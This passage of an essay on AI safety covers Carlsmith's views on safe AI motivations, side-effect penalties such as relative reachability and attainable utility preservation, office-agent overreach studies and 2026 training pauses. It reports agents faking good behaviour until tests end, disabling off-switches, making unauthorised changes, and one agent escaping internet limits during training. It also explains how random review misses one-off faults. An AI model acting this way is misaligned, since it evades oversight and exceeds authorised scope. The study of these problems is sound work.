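Carlsmith does not think motives of this kind are easy to create. A system may avoid a forbidden action by finding a close substitute, and developers must also decide how much weight to give each rule. Suppose lying carries a penalty of 100 points and the most profitable lie gains 20. The system stays honest until it discovers a lie worth 150. If developers raise the penalty to a million points, a routine email with a one-in-1,000 chance of containing something that counts as a lie carries an expected penalty of 1,000 points, so the system will refuse to send it if it is worth less than that. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for similar reasons. Developers would therefore have to find a weight between the two extremes, and new options could make that weight too low or too high.

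A rule may also stop constraining the system when the system's concepts change. The river system might have learned never to take control of public resources itself. In the assembly, millions of delegates control the water, but the system designed and trained them all. Whether the rule forbids this depends on what the system takes "itself" to mean. Carlsmith notes that developers must also stop a system from building successors that lack its scruples, though he thinks an approach that prevents other rogue behaviour might well prevent this too.

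One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that rules about actions would be ingrained deeply enough. The commenter argues that if training mainly rewards results, the part of the system that makes plans will aim at results. The system may then treat a rule as something to get around, and a possible order to stop as an obstacle to finishing the task. This is a serious objection to Carlsmith's approach because he agrees that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results.

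### The first try that matters

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over, because an AI that failed the test could actually do so.

People sometimes succeed in conditions they couldn't test beforehand. Someone can be confident that their best friend wouldn't kill them, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon. AI is harder because developers may misjudge its behaviour even in safe tests, and because it may deliberately behave well until a test is over. Developers also can't create some conditions for a test, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer. As systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe, and developers face each new set of dangerous situations for the first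 time.

He divides the task into four steps:

1. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. They make sure that it isn't faking its good behaviour.
3. They study how its behaviour carries over to new inputs until they can justifiably expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. They give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

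Self-generated distribution shift matters most at the third step, where Carlsmith lists several things that could go wrong even if the AI is honest. A better chance of gaining power may make the AI more tempted to seek it, more options may reveal that a refusal was shallow, and greater intelligence may disturb the AI's concepts or ethics. In the later essay, he adds that powerful AI could change the world enough to cause a large distribution shift by itself, though much depends on whether developers can keep training it on the changed world.

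Yudkowsky and Soares expect the jump from safe to dangerous inputs to be large, because a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith answers that developers may be able to keep the jump small. They could increase a system's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before using it for anything important. They could also keep training it on its real work. In the extreme case, they would review a random sample of that work, and the AI could not tell which pieces would be in the sample. The dangerous situations would then come from the same distribution as the training data.

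Random review is good at finding repeated faults. If overseers examine a random 5% of a system's work, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 faults, but only a 5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. The river officials could learn a lot from a random sample of water agreements, but sampling won't help them oversee the decision to create the assembly, which happens only once.

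Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about systems of intermediate ability. But he finds it extremely scary to rely on powerful AI whose motives people don't understand, and thinks developers should be "trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

### Extending human concepts to a changed world

The officials still have to decide what "accountable" means. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares this kind of problem to the one a model faces with unfamiliar data. People learn a concept from ordinary cases and become less sure of it as the cases become stranger. Philosophers compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise one or the other when they conflict.

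There may be no single correct way to extend values to unfamiliar cases. Careful people who start from similar values can disagree about whether to use pigs in medical experiments because they extend those values differently. They may still care a great deal that AI extends their concepts in a way they would endorse. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of this kind of reasoning, and is more concerned about whether it will be disposed to use it.

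Accountability used to combine voters' power to remove a minister with their power to demand an explanation. In the assembly, residents can overrule their delegates, perhaps more easily than they could remove a minister, but nobody may be able to explain why a particular farm lost its water after several thousand linked bargains. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this is more or less accountable than the old system.

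The system can often ask people, and Carlsmith thinks this will settle many cases. But sometimes people won't understand the question, there won't be time to ask it, or the wording will determine the answer. Suppose the river system can predict that officials will approve the assembly if it describes overruling a delegate as "a right to withdraw", and reject it if it describes the same act as "cancelling your neighbours' agreements". Both descriptions are accurate, but by choosing between them the system would in effect make the decision itself.

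Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systematically manipulated people. People have no well-developed account of manipulation beyond obvious cases such as brainwashing. He suggests that developers could first build AI that avoids plainly rogue behaviour, then use it to help with the subtler questions. That may be too late to address manipulation, because the systems helping with this research could already manipulate the researchers.

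A commenter on his essay adds that people's philosophical views conflict so widely that many of them must be wrong. Developers would therefore have to either impose one tradition on everybody or have AI reproduce the whole range, and neither option is attractive. The three river regions, for example, might well disagree about whether a software delegate can represent a person at all.

Carlsmith takes some comfort that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. He thinks such mistakes threaten humanity's future only if they lead it down the wrong path more permanently, which he says could happen in global governance after very advanced AI arrives. The officials could therefore try the assembly before agreeing on whether it is accountable, provided they can still dissolve it and can learn how it is working from people and records the delegates do not control.

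## Limiting how much and how fast AI changes the world

An assembly that officials can dissolve is safer than one they can't, whether or not they understand it. Developers can apply the same idea more widely by having AI systems change fewer things, or change them more slowly. If the world drifts half as fast from what a system has learned, the gap that builds up between retrainings is half as large, even if nobody can retrain the system any faster.

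### Penalising the loss of options

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed giving agents a reason to avoid large effects on their environment, because random changes are more likely to be bad than good. It also described the difficulty, which researchers still face, of choosing a baseline state of the world against which to measure changes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward r:

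r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state that the agent's action produced, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In a world without chance, R(s; x) is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from s to x and γ is 1 or slightly less. If the agent cannot get from s to x, R(s; x) is 0. The penalty is the average loss of access across all states, and gaining access to some states doesn't offset losing access to others.

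In one of their grid worlds, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Suppose the world has 100 states and γ is 1. If the corner push makes 60 states unreachable and the sideways push makes 5 unreachable, the penalties are 0.6β and 0.05β, so the longer route can easily be worth taking.

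Krakovna and colleagues scaled their scores so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did an agent with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state itself unreachable. Neither push let the agent restore the exact original arrangement, so the simpler penalty was the same for both. With relative reachability, the agent scored close to 1.

### Choosing the baseline

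The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works if the agent is the only cause of change. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, many earlier states can no longer be reached, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt. With relative reachability, this agent scored 0, compared with 0.8 for an agent with no penalty.

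An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. An agent penalized for deviating from this baseline lets a customer eat sushi from a conveyor belt, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But if the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break, the vase counts as a deviation as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. With γ below 1, relative reachability scored 0 here, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

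A stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems in these grids. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for a change and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Putting a vase on the belt then counts as breaking it, even if the vase falls several steps later.

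This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive choice. The problem will become more common as people depend more on AI, because a hospital that relies on an agent, for example, may have no safe way for the agent to do nothing.

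### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

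P(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one an agent's designers should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals, and pushing a crate into a corner would reduce these to 4 and 9. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by 20 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.23. A push that left the goals at 9.5 and 10 would have a scaled penalty of about 0.02.

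The agent is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. This discourages it from disabling its off-switch when its designers want to shut it down, because an agent that does so can pursue more goals than one that is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalising gains should also slow the growth of the agent's options.

Turner and colleagues tested several agent designs in five grid environments. In each one, the agent had to avoid a different action: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

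| Design | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | None |

The successful design used a perfect model of the grid to plan nine steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test because it did not account for the delayed effect. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so those two features probably mattered more than the choice between states and goals.

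### Scores in a larger world

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. The game SafeLife has billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a board lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, while fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its points. The side-effect score compares the green patterns on the final board with those that would have existed without the agent, and a perfect score is 0.

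Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing the agent by λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static boards where the agent had to build patterns, a λ of 1 reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, while task performance fell from 48% to 42% of the maximum. With a λ of 2, side effects fell to 0.13 and performance to 27%.

The same penalty backfired on boards where yellow cells kept appearing at random. When the agent had to remove patterns there, setting λ to 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 (about what chance alone produces) to 0.91. The agent was destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state.

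In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did better with attainable utility preservation. They used one auxiliary goal, which came from a network that had learned to compress views of the board into a single number, and they did not tell the agent that green cells mattered.

| Task | Reward, compared with ordinary training | Side effects, as a share of those from ordinary training |
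|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy boards | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns, easy boards | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, random growth | 111% | 39% |

The results on boards with random growth are impressive because the simpler penalty usually left its agent with no reward there. But the benefit was uneven, with a reduction of only a quarter on another task. As Turner and colleagues increased the penalty, the agents became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

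The agents were tested on the same boards they trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of boards grew. This is a serious limitation here because an agent has to learn how its actions affect its auxiliary goals, and when it invents something new, it has to estimate those effects in an unfamiliar situation. The penalty may therefore be least accurate for the inventions that cause the most self-generated shift.

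### Side effects of language-model agents

Research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly measured them rather than training agents to avoid them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of permitted changes. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage was not permitted to also comment on the linked internal ticket.

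Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of runs where they achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, the agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. In a smaller study of 115 tasks, a policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of goals they achieved fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

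In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used a method closer to Turner's. In a text game, they penalised choices that other models scored very differently from the least harmful option. This reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

These results suggest that people can reduce everyday overreach with moderate downsides. The office tests used models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. But a list of permitted changes offers little protection when a permitted action has enormous consequences, such as publishing a new chemical process.

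### Wanted changes and combined changes

People often want an AI system to change the world. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Designers have to set β low enough that the agent will break eggs but high enough that it will walk around a vase.

New inventions can make it impossible to find a penalty weight β that leads an agent to work carefully. Suppose a careful way of making a vaccine earns a reward of 100 with a penalty of 20β, and a careless way earns 115 with a penalty of 30β. Any β between 1.5 and 5 leads the agent to make the vaccine carefully. Then the agent discovers a better vaccine, which earns 300 with a penalty of 60β if made carefully and 400 with a penalty of 70β if made carelessly. The agent now prefers the careful method to the careless one only if β is above 10, but any β above 5 makes the careful method worse than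 doing nothing, so no value of β leads the agent to make the better vaccine carefully.

Penalties on individual agents can also fail to prevent harm that many agents cause together. Suppose the fish in a river die if it loses half its water, and 1,000 agents each draw 0.08% of it at once, taking 80% in total. Each agent compares this outcome with what would have happened if it alone had drawn nothing. The river would still have lost 79.92% of its water and the fish would still have died, so no agent is penalized for their deaths. A limit on total withdrawals would protect the fish, but someone has to set it for the whole river.

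### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Developers can also slow AI as a whole. In 2026 two leading companies paused some of their own work, mainly to make it more secure.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said in August that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its upcoming model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the pause to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.

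Some larger training runs stayed on hold longer. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had separately slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, though Astra was not involved in the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

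Anthropic at first insisted its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

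Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a broader approach on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to the news agency ANI, the September piece proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could help outsiders notice problems sooner, but they would not slow AI by themselves.

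### Which pauses reduce self-generated shift

A training pause delays systems that would have more actions available to them, but the systems already in use keep writing code and dealing with customers. If the pause also stops updates to those systems, it can widen the gap between the world they were trained on and the world they now work in.

Slower deployment reduces the drift more directly. A company could release an agent to 5% of its customers for three months, which would limit the agent's effects and leave the other customers as a comparison group. Agents inside the company could still change their surroundings, as the ones that built the message board did. OpenAI's restrictions on code and internet tools in its research clusters addressed these changes. Slowing economic change would require limits on how fast firms hand work and decisions to AI, and no AI company can impose those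 limits on its own.

Better monitoring can make oversight much faster while slowing AI only a little. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that OpenAI aims for alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being watched. With a fixed number of chips, the company could run about a sixth fewer agents. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and with this monitoring it might learn of a similar incident in half an hour.

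### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection concerns competition. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the leading systems.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weak one against a short pause. A developer with a six-month lead that stops for two weeks loses less than a tenth of its lead. Altman also expects the incentives to shift: "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." That may be optimistic, since Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers might cut corners on safety for a competitive advantage if a side-effect penalty lowered performance.

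Delay also postpones benefits. If a new model would lead to treatments that save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month delay means 3,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster killing ten million people by more than 0.03 percentage points. But a delay saves nobody if the same dangerous release happens three months later. If training pauses but people keep using existing models, they lose only the improvement a new model would bring.

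Uneven compliance is another problem. If companies responsible for 80% of AI activity halve it, the total falls by 40%, or by less if their customers move to competitors. Even a partial reduction helps with self-generated shift, which depends partly on the total amount of activity. It helps much less if the main danger is one very capable system, since a single company that refuses to slow down could build it.

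### What a pause would have to find out

Developers have to use the time a pause gives them to learn something. While a model stays fixed, they can measure how much its surroundings keep changing and compare them with places that don't use it. They also need to know how long they take to notice and correct a problem. If the world would change too much in that time, they should resume at a slower pace.

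Developers also have to show that their repairs work on failures they didn't use to design those repairs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases of a given kind, they need about 30,000 random trials without a failure. Two weeks may be enough to run that many short tests, but not to see how customers' habits or an industry will adapt. Developers should also decide in advance which results would let them resume, because the pressure to restart will grow as the pause continues.

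OpenAI reviewed each kind of research work separately, which is a useful example to follow, although the review dealt with security rather than wider changes to the world. Developers can't find out during a pause what a more capable system would invent, so they should resume in small steps and repeat the measurements after each one.
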